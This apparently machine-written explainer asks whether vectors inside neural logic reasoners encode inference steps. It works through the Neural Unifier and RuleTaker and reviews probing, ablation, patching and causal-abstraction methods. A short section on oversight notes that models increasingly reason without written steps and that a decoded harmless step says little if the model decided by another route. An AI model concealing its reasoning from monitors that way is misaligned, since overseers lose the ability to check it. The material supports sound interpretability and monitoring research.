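# Can the Vectors Inside a Neural Reasoner Be Read as Inference Steps?

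## Reasoning units, their vectors and the steps one hopes to find

A neural network can answer a question that takes several steps of inference without writing any of the steps down. Between the question and the answer, it produces only vectors, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred or a thousand long. Researchers want to know whether these vectors correspond to parts of a logical inference, such as an intermediate conclusion, the facts behind it or the rule that links them. Some of the networks they study are small and built for logic puzzles, while others are large language models. All of them have a reasoning unit, meaning a network, or part of one, that takes a question and some facts or rules and outputs vectors from which further computation produces an answer.

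### Facts, rules and proofs

The usual test problem consists of some facts, some rules and a query, which is a statement to label true or false. Picco, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Unification for Logic Reasoning over Natural Language*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. Slightly reworded, the part that matters is this:

- Fact: Bob is rough.
- Rule: If someone is smart then they are green.
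- Rule: If someone is rough then they are green.

The query is "Bob is green". It is not among the facts, so a solver has to use the rules. In backward chaining, the solver starts from the query and works back. The first rule ends in "they are green", which matches the query when Bob replaces "someone". "Bob is green" would therefore follow from "Bob is smart", which becomes the new query. No fact matches it and no rule leads to it, so the solver returns to the original query and tries the second rule. In the same way, this rule yields the new query "Bob is rough", which is among the facts, so the proof is complete.

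The matching step in the middle is called unification. In logic, unification means finding a substitution (here, Bob for "someone") that makes two expressions identical. Picco and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the whole step from a query to a simpler query that would settle it. They write this as a function, u(qₙ, K) = qₙ₋₁, where K is the collection of facts and rules and qₙ is a query n steps away from the facts. A second function, fact checking, does the final lookup, with f(q₀, K) true if q₀ is in K and false otherwise. A solver that always picked the right branch would apply unification n times and fact checking once.

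An inference step is one application of a rule. Applied backwards, the rule turns the query "Bob is green" into the simpler query "Bob is rough". Applied forwards, it turns the known statement "Bob is rough" into the new statement "Bob is green". A network that answers correctly might do either of these, or neither.

Proof depth is the number of steps in the shortest proof. "Bob is green" has depth 1 here, since neither the lookup nor the dead end through "smart" counts. Picco and colleagues took their puzzles from *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020), which has a version where Bob is big and round, big people are rough, and all rough people are green. In that version the same query has depth 2, because a solver must first work out "Bob is rough", an intermediate conclusion that does not appear in the text, the question or the answer. A trace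 of "Bob is rough" in a network's vectors needs explaining only when the input doesn't contain that sentence.

Some proofs are also trees rather than chains. A rule can have two conditions, as in "if someone is young and round then they are kind", and each condition may need its own proof. Clark and colleagues define depth by the shallowest such tree, so a depth-2 proof can involve three rule applications. Assigning one vector to each step therefore suits a chain better than a tree.

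In the version where Bob is big and round, "Bob is kind" counts as false because nothing in the puzzle makes him young. Strictly speaking, the statement merely does not follow, but the closed-world assumption treats whatever the facts and rules cannot prove as false. This convention gives every query a definite label, which is convenient for training a network, but it leaves some answers with no proof behind them. "Bob is green" has proof steps that one could hope to find in a vector. It is much less clear what the vector for "Bob is kind" should look like, since every attempt to prove it fails.

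### How a network answers without writing a proof

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one in a table learned during training. This vector is called an embedding. More loosely, the term also covers any vector that a network uses to represent a sentence, a formula or an internal state.

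The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, for each position in the text, an operation called attention computes a weighted mixture of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the vectors. A small network then processes each position separately. The layer adds the results to the vectors it received and passes on the sums. The vector at the word "Bob" starts out with little more than the name, but some layers later it can carry information from the rest of the puzzle.

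In the depth-2 version, one layer could in principle combine "Bob is big" with "big people are rough" and add something equivalent to "rough" to Bob's vector. A later layer could combine this with "all rough people are green". Together, these steps would form a proof carried out entirely in numbers. Whether trained networks do anything like this has to be tested, because nobody programs the layers to work this way. Training only adjusts the network's internal weights until its answers match the labels.

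Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a transformer with 24 layers, this way. Each puzzle had up to 16 facts and 9 rules in simple English. The network turned the whole text into a single number, with positive meaning "true", and its training included no proofs. After training on problems up to depth 3, it answered 97.6% of depth-5 problems correctly. A copy trained only on lookups answered 11.2% of them correctly, far worse than guessing, because it had learned to label a statement false unless the text stated it outright.

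These results concern inputs and outputs, and Clark and colleagues explicitly left open whether the network "reasons" and what that would even mean. They got somewhat closer to an answer by removing one sentence of the puzzle at a time and asking again about each provable statement. When the removed sentence was essential to every proof, a correct "true" should have changed to "false", and in 81% of cases it did. In the other 19%, the network kept answering "true" although no proof remained, so at least on the altered puzzle something other than a valid proof was producing the answer. By collecting the sentences whose removal changed the answer, the researchers could recover exactly the right set of supporting sentences for over 70% of the provable statements. This test doesn't show in what order the network combined the sentences, if there was one, or whether "Bob is rough" came up as an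 intermediate step.

Large language models usually answer hard questions by first writing out a chain of thought in ordinary text. Latent reasoning models, as *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes them, replace this long written rationale with a fixed number of internal states. These states are vectors, and they are the only record of the intermediate work.

### Three claims about a vector

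Picco and colleagues built the Neural Unifier, a network that turns a query into a vector meant to stand in for a simpler query. They ended by asking whether that vector bears any relationship to an interpretable representation. A "yes" could mean that the inference step can be decoded from the vector, that the vector has the structure of the step, or that the network uses the step to get its answer. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

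Decodability is the least demanding standard. To test for it, one collects vectors from many puzzles, trains a small model (a probe) to predict from each vector whether the query has become "Bob is rough" or "Bob is smart", and tries the probe on new puzzles. If it does clearly better than guessing, the step is decodable. But *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) calls decodability "a property of a reader". It shows what someone with a probe can get out of the vector, and the network may not use that information. People often use "representation" to mean no more than this. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several disciplines use the word, places carrying information at the first of its levels and adds use only at later ones. It also notes that neuroscientists who find that neural responses correlate with some property of a stimulus often take this to imply that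 other brain regions use the information.

The claim about structure is that the vector has parts, and that they match the parts of the step. "Bob is rough" consists of a person and a property. If the vector does too, then changing the property should have the same effect whoever the person is:

v(Bob is rough) − v(Bob is smart) ≈ v(Dave is rough) − v(Dave is smart)

A decodable vector need not behave like this. The network might give every statement its own arbitrary code, and a probe could learn the codes one by one. That probe would fail on a pairing of person and property absent from its training data, whereas a probe that reads separate parts would have a fair chance. The parts do not have to be individual numbers in the vector. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) observes that a trained network often matches a higher-level algorithm only after some translation,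 such as a rotation of the space in which its vectors lie. Allowing a translation is reasonable, but the more freedom it has, the weaker the evidence a match provides.

Another criterion, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes from the philosopher Harding, is that the system must perform its task using the information that a pattern of activity carries about a property. To test this for Bob, one would leave the text of the depth-1 puzzle alone but change the content of the vector from "Bob is rough" to "Bob is smart" partway through the computation. Nothing supports "Bob is smart", so a network that relies on this content should now answer "false". If it still answers "true", it reached "green" without using that content.

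The same idea works for mistakes. Suppose that Bob is not rough in some puzzle, but the network's vector decodes as "rough". If the network uses the vector, it should wrongly conclude that Bob is green, and one could predict this error from the vector alone. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* makes the possibility of misrepresentation one of its criteria for representation. *Representation in large language models* says a list of diagnostic criteria need not include it. Whichever paper is right about the concept of representation, correctly predicting an error from a decoded step is good evidence that the decoding has found something real.

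*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example in which information can be decoded from a network's vector but has no effect on its answer. Adapted to Bob, Z is 1 if he is rough and 0 if he is not, with both equally likely, and the network's final vector is Z. The network gives the answer "false" a score of 0 and the answer "true" a score of Z − 2, then outputs the answer with the higher score. Z therefore changes the score for "true" from −2 to −1, but both are below 0, so the network always answers "false". A probe on the vector would be right about Bob every time, including when the network is wrong.

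Real networks are messier, and in them one also has to ask what a vector is used for. In an exploratory experiment, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* studied Qwen3.5-4B, a small open language model, as it wrote out its reasoning about several candidate answers. Just before the model mentioned one candidate, the experimenters replaced its state at layer 20 with the state from just before a mention of another. The model went on to mention that other candidate in 70% of 397 cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention. The swapped state clearly affected which candidate the model mentioned next. Whether it affected the final answer is harder to say, because the experimenters had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

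Use is the hardest of these claims to establish, but it does not imply all the others. A network could rely on an arbitrary code with no parts in it, or have well-structured vectors that play no role in its answer. Some tests of use also don't identify what the network is using. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* sets one internal state at a time to zero and checks whether the final answer changes. This can show that the answer depends on the state, but not which of the state's contents it depends on.

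### Why it matters

Little is at stake with Bob, because anyone can redo the proof. When nobody has an independent solution to a problem, checking a conclusion usually means checking the steps, and each step is easier to judge than the whole.

Steps also help locate errors. When Clark and colleagues tried their networks on hand-written rules about electrical circuits, the network trained on the deepest problems scored 76.7% on the largest rule set, while one trained only up to depth 1 scored 97.5%. They examined the failures and found that nearly all involved a query that matched the conclusion of a rule whose conditions did not hold. They suspected a gap in the training data, but had to infer this from the pattern of wrong answers. If the intermediate steps had been readable, and the network had actually used them, they could have looked for the step that went wrong.

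The more pressing reason is oversight. Mikulik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models which think in human language give overseers an unusual opportunity to check the written reasoning for an intent to misbehave, but they warn that this opportunity may not last. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better pretraining and some changes of architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing anything down. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words, and gives this as a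 reason to inspect the model's internal activity directly. An overseer who does so needs to know whether the model uses the steps that can be decoded from its vectors, because reading a harmless step out of a vector offers little protection if the model reached its decision by another route.

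## How a vector is tested for an inference step, and what each test can show

Most of the evidence about inference steps in vectors comes from four methods. Linear probes and vocabulary projection read a vector without changing the computation, and can show that a step is decodable from it. Researchers can show that the network uses the step by changing the vector, through ablation or activation patching, and measuring the effect on the answer. All four methods work best on problems whose intermediate conclusions the researchers already know. For example, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) combined probes, vocabulary projection and patching on arithmetic tasks in which a formula gives every intermediate value.

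### Reading a vector

A linear probe multiplies the vector h by a matrix of learned weights A, adds a learned vector b, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(Ah + b)

The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add to 1. Suppose h = (2, 1), b is zero, and the rows of A are (1, 1) for "rough" and (1, −1) for "smart". The scores are then 3 and 1, and the probe gives "rough" a probability of 88%. Training adjusts A and b on puzzles with known steps, while the network under study stays fixed. A nonlinear probe puts one or more extra layers between the vector and the scores, so it can detect more complicated patterns.

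Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, needs no training because it borrows the network's own output layer. A language model normally finishes by rescaling its last vector to a standard size and comparing it with one stored vector for each token it knows. These stored vectors are the rows of a matrix, W_U. Vocabulary projection applies the same operation to a vector from an earlier layer:

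p = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

If h = (1, 7) and norm divides by the root mean square of the entries, which is 5 here, the rescaled vector is (0.2, 1.4). If the rows of W_U are (0, 2) for "rough", (2, 0) for "smart" and (1, 1) for "green", the scores are 2.8, 0.4 and 1.6. "Rough" has the highest probability, 72%, and "green" is second with 22%.

The projection produces tokens, so "Bob is rough" will show up at best as the word "rough", without Bob. Earlier layers may also store information in a form that doesn't suit the output layer. The projection then looks like noise, even if a probe could recover the information from the same vector.

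### Changing a vector

The simplest ablation replaces a vector with zeros, or with its average over many inputs. A finer version removes a single direction u, where u has length 1:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

With h = (1, 7) and u = (0, 1), this gives (1, 0), which removes all the support for "rough" in the example above. If the answer changes, something in the removed part mattered, but the test doesn't identify what it was.

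Activation patching is more specific because it replaces a vector with one from another run of the same network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". An experimenter saves an internal vector while the network processes one prompt, inserts it while the network processes the other, and measures how far the answer shifts between Rome and Paris. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so the swap tests only for what differs between them.

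For Bob, take the puzzle in which he is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green. In a corrupted copy he is calm instead of big, which makes "Bob is green" false. Suppose that the network's score for "true" minus its score for "false" is 4 on the clean puzzle and −2 on the corrupted one. The experimenter runs the corrupted puzzle again with Bob's vector at layer 10 taken from the clean run, and the difference rises to 2.5. The share of clean behaviour restored is:

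(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses a measure of this kind and notes that it can fall below 0 or above 1. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, compare all the output probabilities instead of two scores. Their formula is 1 − KL(patched)/KL(corrupted), where KL measures how far a run's output probabilities are from the clean run's.

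A score of 0.75 does not show what the patch carried. Bob's vector may have carried "rough", but it may instead have carried "big", from which later layers could work out the rest, or even "green". A better source puzzle can separate these possibilities. Suppose Bob is muddy in the source puzzle, which has a rule that muddy people are rough but no rule about green, and the receiving puzzle has no rule about muddy people. If the patch still changes the answer to "true", neither "muddy" nor "green" explains the change, and "rough" is the natural candidate.

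### The input already contains the step

One might think that a probe tests whether information about the step is present in the vector. In a strict sense, this is hardly ever in doubt. Write X for the puzzle, Z for the vector and S for the proof step. The network computes Z from X by a fixed procedure, so Z can't hold more information about S than X does:

I(Z; S) ≤ I(X; S)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this inequality to BERT, a transformer language model, under the mild assumption that no two sentences produce exactly the same vector. One could then, in principle, recover the sentence from the vector, so the two sides are equal. The same reasoning applies to Bob. The text of a puzzle determines its proof,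 so any vector that preserves the text also contains the proof, whether or not the network has done any inference.

Pimentel and colleagues also estimated how much BERT adds in practice over fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. They trained strong probes on each to label parts of speech in eleven languages, and BERT did better in only five. For grammatical relations between words, it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%. In several languages the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative. The true gain can't be negative, so this shows how much the estimates depend on what a probe can learn from limited data. They concluded that future work should measure how easy a property is to extract from a vector rather than how much information the vector holds about it.

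Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a way to do this. One first fixes a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. Usable information is the improvement that the vector brings to the best predictor in the family:

I_V(Z → S) = H_V(S | ∅) − H_V(S | Z)

The first term is the lowest average loss that a member of V can reach without the vector, and the second is the lowest with it. The main example is an encrypted message. It holds as much information as the plain text, but a reader who can't decrypt it can use almost none of it. Decryption therefore creates usable information, even though it adds no information in the classical sense.

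Layers of a network can also make information more usable. Suppose that a vector has two entries, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that Bob is rough exactly when they match. The vector determines whether Bob is rough, so it carries one bit of information about this, but the information usable by linear probes is zero. If the next layer writes the product of the two entries into a new entry, a linear probe can read the answer from it, and the usable information rises to one bit. A rise in decodability across layers can thus be a sign of computation, but its size depends on V, the family of probes for which the information is usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the measure to what a downstream model can exploit. For a reasoning unit, the downstream model that matters is the rest of the network, which may be able to read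 things that a linear probe cannot, or the reverse.

### Probes that do the work themselves

A strong enough probe could extract "Bob is big" and "big people are rough" from a vector and combine them on its own. It would then correctly predict "rough" even if the network never computed that conclusion.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check on how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language network that predates BERT, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. They called the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task selectivity.

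| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 97.3% on real tags, only 0.1 points above the linear probe, but it could memorise nearly everything, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer scored 96.6% on real tags, slightly below the first layer, but had higher selectivity (31.4).

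Pimentel and colleagues disagree with this use of controls. They see no difference between learning a task from a vector and finding the information in it, so they recommend always using the most accurate probe and see no reason to penalise memorisation. Their argument holds if the goal is to estimate total information. For proof steps, that total is largely known in advance, and it is more useful to find that a simple probe succeeds on the vector where it would have failed on the raw input.

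*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different objection, that vectors can be informative about the control task even when its tags are random, because they encode which word they stand for and each word has a fixed tag. The paper's prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, although other tests suggested that it learned little by itself.

A control also has to rule out the particular shortcut that a probe might take. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that Hewitt and Liang's design suits properties of single words and is harder to extend to whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the design for probes that predict which internal states from a written chain of thought will succeed when patched. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by telling early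 from late. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves their link with position and breaks any other. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Random labels may not reveal that a probe is applying Bob's rules itself, because applying a rule is different from memorising labels. A more direct check is to train the same probe on the input embeddings, on earlier layers, and on a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe finds "rough" about as well in those cases, the trained network's later layers contribute little to its accuracy.

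### Steps that the network leaves unused

Controls cannot show that the network uses what a probe finds because, as Belinkov notes, researchers train the probe separately from the network. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested for use by deleting what a probe finds. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until linear probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the reduced vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

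A probe was 85% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Deleting this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting broad part of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut that accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, whereas deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. BERT's last step evidently depended on part of speech but, as far as one can tell, not on phrase beginnings. When the researchers hid the word BERT had to predict, deleting the information about phrase beginnings lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, barely more than random deletion did.

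Each drop in accuracy has to be compared with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. Erasing labels for grammatical relations required removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and accuracy fell to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the drop is not evidence about grammar. The main results also cover only the last step before the output, and Elazar and colleagues note that BERT may process phrase beginnings in earlier layers and no longer use them at the end.

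### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Tests of structure have a problem similar to the strong-probe problem. Many of them rely on causal abstraction, in which a network counts as implementing an algorithm if changes to its vectors have the same effects as corresponding changes to the algorithm's variables. An alignment map φ translates a vector into new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable such as Bob's intermediate property. The experimenter swaps those coordinates with the ones from another input, translates the result back into an ordinary vector, and runs the rest of the network. The test measures how often the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. Under the definition, the map must be reversible but need not be simple.

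Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps this test is close to empty. For any network and any algorithm, a map with perfect agreement exists under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different vectors at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some vector that leads to it.
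4. One can group the network's parts to follow the order in which the algorithm computes its variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works by having the map run the whole algorithm. Every input produces a distinct vector, so the map can identify the input, look up the value that the algorithm's variable would have, and write it into the coordinates reserved for that variable. After a swap, the coordinates may describe a combination that no real input produces. But each output has some vector that leads to it, so the reverse map can return a vector that yields the algorithm's answer.

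A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps. In one task, a small network had to judge whether two comparisons, x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄, are both true or both false. With a nonlinear map, a copy of the network with random weights agreed with the proposed algorithm on over 80% of swaps, compared with about 50% for guessing. In another task, language models from the Pythia family completed sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Agreement reached 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. This result goes further than the theorem, whose fifth assumption doesn't hold here.

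An obvious response is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues tracked a 410-million-parameter Pythia model through training and found that a complex nonlinear map fitted almost perfectly throughout, while a linear map's agreement rose roughly in step with the model's performance. They take this as a hint in favour of linear maps but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too. Using only linear maps also assumes that networks store the variables being tested linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always.

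Another option is to require a map to work on cases absent from its training. In the sentence task, the learned maps failed when the test sentences contained new names. In the Bob example, a map should therefore have to work on new people, properties and rules. This requirement doesn't depend on any theory of how networks store information, but it can't rule out every map that has learned a general rule of its own.

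### How interventions mislead

Zero ablation replaces a vector with zeros, which the network may never produce in normal use. If the answer then changes, the cause could be the disturbance rather than the loss of a step. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score outputs during AI training, labels zero ablation as outside the normal range "by construction". Heimersheim and Nanda consider replacing the vector with an average somewhat better, and they generally prefer patching, which inserts vectors that the network did produce. But patching can still create combinations that no input would, such as a text in which Bob is calm alongside a vector that represents him as rough.

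A patch that only scrambles the computation can also appear to restore the clean behaviour. In the earlier example, the difference between the scores for "true" and "false" was −2 on the corrupted puzzle. Scrambling might make the two scores equal, and the formula would then give (0 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 33% of the clean behaviour restored. For this reason Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the separate scores as well as their difference. They still favour the difference over accuracy, which misses effects too small to change the answer.

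Patching a clean vector into a corrupted run tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching a corrupted vector into a clean run tests whether the clean vector it replaces is necessary. Consider the rule that young and round people are kind, and suppose that the network stores "young" and "round" in different places. Restoring only one of them doesn't bring back the answer, but corrupting either one breaks it. Suppose instead that Bob is both smart and rough, and that either property makes him green. Restoring one is enough to bring back the answer, but corrupting only one has no effect, even if the network normally relies on both.

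Heimersheim and Nanda describe backups of this second kind among attention heads, the units that carry information between positions. Some heads become active only when others fail. In one study they cite, such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so an experimenter who ablated the original part would see only about 30% of its contribution. If removing a vector leaves the answer unchanged, the network did not need that vector, but it may still have been using it.

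### Tests for a convincing mapping

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard statistical analysis appeared to show brain regions responding to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar false positives from work on neural networks. Probes, causal abstraction and methods for finding circuits have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, the paper shows that a simple probe on a BERT with random weights can predict to some extent whether a review was positive. It proposes repeating the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network. Twenty copies can be enough, because a real network no different in kind from them would have only a 1 in 21 chance (just under 5%) of scoring higher than all of them.

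Random weights are an easy opponent, since a trained network will differ from them in many ways. Aswal and colleagues therefore add matched controls, trained models that lack only the mechanism under discussion. For a claim that some vector stands for "Bob is rough", a demanding set of tests would look like this:

1. A simple decoder finds the step in puzzles with new people, properties and rules, including puzzles whose text never states it.
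2. The same decoder does clearly worse on the input embeddings, on randomised copies, on matched controls, and on labels that permit only shortcuts.
3. Changing "rough" to "smart" in the vector changes the answer as the rules predict. A random change of the same size does not.
4. The effect appears when researchers restore the step and when they remove it. If only restoring works, they look for backups and remove those at the same time.
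5. When the decoder finds a wrong step, the network gives the wrong answer that follows from it.
6. At least one of these results contradicts a rival explanation, for example that the network has learned to go straight from "big" to "green".

Competing explanations can pass all of these tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a high score for one explanation does not rule out an equally high score for an incompatible one, and that preferring simpler explanations does not always decide between them. In such cases, it recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, or designing an intervention for which they predict different results.

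## The Neural Unifier and the question its authors left open

The Neural Unifier is a good first case because its design has one specific place where an inference step should appear. Picco and colleagues wanted a network to learn backward chaining without training on proofs. They trained one part to look up facts, and another to turn a harder query into vectors that the first part could look up. If this works as intended, the second part should turn "Bob is green" into vectors that represent "Bob is rough". They left open whether "the output embedding of the Neural Unification unit" corresponds to anything a person can interpret. They did not test this, but their accuracy figures provide a good deal of evidence about it.

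### Two networks wired together

Both parts are copies of BERT. The fact-checking unit takes the facts and rules, followed by a query, and outputs the probability that the query is true. Picco and colleagues trained it on 58,844 queries of depth 0, which need only a lookup, and it answered 99.97% of new ones correctly. They then froze it, so later training could not change it.

The unification unit takes the same facts and rules with a deeper query. Like any transformer, it outputs one vector for each token. Write C for the embeddings of the facts and rules, and qₙ for those of the query. The unit turns (C, qₙ) into a new sequence (C₀, q₀). The wiring discards C₀, puts the original C back, and passes the result to the frozen fact-checking unit (FU):

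p = FU(C, q₀)

Here p is the probability of "true", and q₀ goes where the embeddings of a written query would normally go. The fact-checking unit needs the original context because it can only look up facts that are in its input. Without this change, the unification unit would have to reproduce every fact in C₀ as well as transform the query. Picco and colleagues found that training went faster once the unit no longer had to reproduce the facts. The change also prevents the unit from adding "Bob is green" to the facts instead of transforming the query.

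The unification unit runs only once per query, so it has to take a depth-5 query to depth 0 in a single pass. Any intermediate queries would at best appear inside its layers. q₀ is a short row of vectors, one for each token of the original query. This format works for changing "Bob is green" to "Bob is rough". But if only people who are both young and round are kind, no single lookup is equivalent to "Bob is kind".

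Training uses nothing but the label y, which is 1 for true and 0 for false:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The error signal passes back through the frozen fact-checking unit and adjusts the unification unit. Picco and colleagues write that this forces the unification unit to mimic unification, but it only forces the unit to get the label right. Suppose that the puzzle also states that Alan is blue. If q₀ matches the embedding of "Bob is rough", the fact-checking unit finds the fact and might give p = 0.99, for a loss of 0.01. If q₀ matches "Alan is blue" instead, the loss is just as low. The unification unit receives the whole puzzle, so it could work out the answer by any method and then signal "true" by producing a q₀ that matches any stated fact. q₀ doesn't even have to match a sentence, as long as its vectors make the frozen unit output "true".

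### Accuracy on deeper queries

The puzzles come from Clark and colleagues, whose RuleTaker is a single transformer trained to label queries directly. Picco and colleagues trained one Neural Unifier on depth-1 queries and another on depth-2 queries, and compared them with RuleTakers they built on the same version of BERT. The table gives accuracy in percent for the depth-2 Neural Unifier (NU) and for a RuleTaker (RT) trained on depths 0 to 2.

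| Depth | Unprovable queries | RT, all queries | NU, all queries | RT, provable | NU, provable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2 | 99.9 | 34.4 | 99.9 | 94.6 |
| 1 | 56.3 | 95.0 | 44.0 | 93.3 | 98.2 |
| 2 | 33.6 | 87.4 | 64.9 | 91.6 | 98.2 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 72.4 | 79.2 | 85.9 | 99.3 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 59.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 | 98.7 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 53.0 | 95.0 | 74.4 | 98.4 |

At depth 5, the Neural Unifier scored 95.0%, against 53.0% for the RuleTaker. Clark and colleagues' version of the RuleTaker, which used the larger RoBERTa, scored 37.2% at that depth when trained up to depth 2. Going by these scores, the Neural Unifier learned something from depth-2 queries that carries over to much deeper ones.

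Oddly, though, the Neural Unifier's overall accuracy rises as the queries get harder, and is lowest at depth 0, where the answer only has to be looked up. Picco and colleagues traced this to queries without a proof. They call a query provable if the puzzle proves either the query or its opposite. The remaining queries get their labels from the closed-world assumption. Clark and colleagues define the depth of these unprovable queries as the depth of the shallowest failed proof attempt. Most depth-0 queries in the test set are unprovable, but hardly any depth-5 queries are. On provable queries alone, the Neural Unifier did well at every depth.

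To cover both kinds, Picco and colleagues averaged the Neural Unifier's predictions with the RuleTaker's, using weights tuned separately for each depth. The combination scored 99.9% at depth 0, the same as the RuleTaker alone, and 95.0% at depth 5, the same as the Neural Unifier alone. These weights are hard to use in practice because finding a query's depth usually requires solving it.

### Queries without a proof

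The paper says that the Neural Unifier does not work so well on unprovable queries, but gives no accuracy for them. One can calculate it from the table. If s is the share of unprovable queries, a the accuracy on provable ones and x the accuracy on unprovable ones, then:

overall accuracy = s · x + (1 − s) · a

At depth 0 this gives x = (34.4 − 0.308 × 94.6) / 0.692, or 7.6%. At depth 1 x is 1.9%, and at depths 2 to 5 it is −0.9%, −5.4%, −16.4% and −1.6%. Accuracy can't be negative, so the published figures can't all be exact. They are inconsistent by up to 1.5 percentage points, and dividing by a small share of unprovable queries magnifies the error. An error of that size would move x by only two to five points at depths 0 to 2, so those estimates are fairly safe. At depth 5, where the test set has about 68 unprovable queries, it would move x by 44 points.

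Other figures in the tables disagree by much more. The tables list the depth-1 Neural Unifier at 66.0% overall at depth 5 but 30.6% on provable queries. Since 96.6% of the queries are provable, the overall score could not have been above 33%. The RuleTaker's 53.0% overall at depth 5 is also too low to fit with its 74.4% on provable queries, so the size of the Neural Unifier's advantage there is uncertain. But the figures for the depth-2 Neural Unifier are consistent enough to show that it got nearly all unprovable queries wrong, at least up to depth 2. The same formula gives the RuleTaker 99.9%, 96.3% and 79.1% on unprovable queries at those depths.

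Guessing would have given about 50%, so a network that scores near zero must be systematically giving the opposite of the correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with unification. If the unit did turn "Bob is kind" into "Bob is young", and the puzzle didn't state that Bob is young, the fact-checking unit, which handles missing facts almost perfectly, would correctly answer "false". At depth 0, the unification unit would only have to leave the query unchanged, but adding it in front of a nearly perfect fact checker lowers accuracy to 34.4%. Its training included no depth-0 queries, which may partly explain the drop, but it included none at depths 3 to 5 either.

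### A shortcut through the word "not"

The way Clark and colleagues generated their queries suggests an explanation. For each puzzle, they took statements that follow from it, kept some as true queries, and negated others to get false ones. They also took statements with no proof, which count as false, and negated half of them to get true queries. In a puzzle that contains no negation, this produces four kinds of query. The last column shows the answers of a network that outputs "true" unless the query contains "not".

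| Query | Situation | Correct label | Answer by the "not" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is green | Provable | True | True |
| Bob is not green | Opposite is provable | False | False |
| Bob is kind | No proof | False | True |
| Bob is not kind | No proof that he is kind | True | False |

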